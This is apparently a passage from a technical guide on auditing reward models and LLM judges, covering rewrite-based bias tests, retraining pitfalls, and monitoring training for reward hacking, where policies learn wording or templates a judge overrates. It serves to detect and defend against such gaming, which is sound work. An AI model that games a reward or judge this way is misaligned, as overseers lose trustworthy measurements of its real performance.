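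*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a rewrite lowers the reward model's confidence in the better response, even if the ranking stays the same. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the margins in the table to confidences of 0.65 and 0.52. A reward model fails the audit if the loss of confidence is statistically significant and its effect size, the average loss divided by its standard deviation, exceeds a limit that the user sets. The test statistic is the effect size times the square root of the number of response pairs, so an effect size of 0.2 gives 1 with 25 pairs, which could easily be chance, and 2.8 with 200. This measure would miss a penalty that lowers both responses' scores equally, so a developer should also report the false penalty itself.

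### Writing matched versions

A safe way to write both versions is to work from one outline that lists every claim, condition and supposition. Someone who hasn't seen the outline can then list the claims in each version, and the developer discards any pair whose lists differ. This would catch a paraphrase of Text B that drops the condition that p + 2 is larger than 3. The invalid versions need the same fault in both wordings, preferably one that a counterexample can confirm. The two wordings should also be the same length, or the test can't separate the effect of intricacy from that of length.

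Language models can write many more versions, but they also make changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review full of typing errors, which a reward model scored at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel had no effect.

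For elaborate reasoning, the developer would turn a plain proof into a nested one, turn that back into a plain one, and compare the two rewrites. The method assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions. This could be false if simplifying a proof loses more conditions than nesting it does, so the developer would still need to check that the rewrites preserve the proof's meaning.

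Reber and colleagues included complexity among the attributes they tested. Their results suggest that a reward model designed to correct several biases, including a preference for length, may have begun to penalise complexity.

Retraining a reward model after a failed test can teach it to penalise elaborate valid arguments. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds the misleading feature only to the rejected response, so that the reward model learns not to rely on that feature. If a developer added nested clauses only to invalid proofs, the reward model could learn to treat nesting as a sign of invalidity. The training pairs should therefore include elaborate valid proofs.

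### Monitoring the reward during training

A judge that passes these tests can still fail later, because training pushes the policy towards wording that the judge overrates. In their runs for *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues scored the policy's answers to separate medical questions every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Under the full rubric, both scores rose at first. The warning sign came around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

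The size of the gap between the two judges' scores proves little, since one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy changes, so on tasks with known answers, accuracy on new problems is a better comparison.

Mahmoud and colleagues take the criteria that the policy has newly learned to satisfy and measure the share that all three reference judges reject. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

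A developer can measure how much of the gain depends on wording by rephrasing the trained policy's outputs and scoring them again. In the Skywork run, the share was about 43%. Rephrasing can itself lower scores, so the developer should also rephrase outputs from before training and subtract any drop in their score. If that drop had been 0.02 in the Skywork run, the share would have been 38%.

A developer can isolate the effect of one part of the reward by training two policies whose rewards differ only in that part. *HERALD* (2026) does this for one penalty term in a reward that checks whether answers are based on retrieved documents. Both runs use the same starting model, random seed, question order and code.

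These measurements mostly expose false rewards. To find false penalties, people have to read right answers that received low scores, without seeing the scores. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a usable procedure, although it was designed to find right answers with bad arguments. Two language models independently rated the arguments behind 239 right answers as rigorous, mostly sound, wrong or unsure. They agreed on 228, and a further model pass and manual review settled the rest. The scale separates flaws that affect the conclusion from harmless ones, a distinction that strict graders often miss. If readers find no false penalties in a random sample of 60, the true share could still be about 5%.

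The sample should also include high-scoring outputs from several stages of training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against inspecting only the latest outputs, because comparing the first and last stages can show that a shortcut exists but not when it began. Its successful cases mainly involved repeated words, structures or templates, which are easier to spot than a gap in an argument.

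When a valid solution gets a low score, rewriting it plainly helps to locate the cause. If the score recovers, the judge was probably penalising the wording. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions that a judge had badly misgraded, using a standard format but keeping the logic of each. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so most of those errors came from how it handled the students' reasoning, and a correction for style would not have fixed them.
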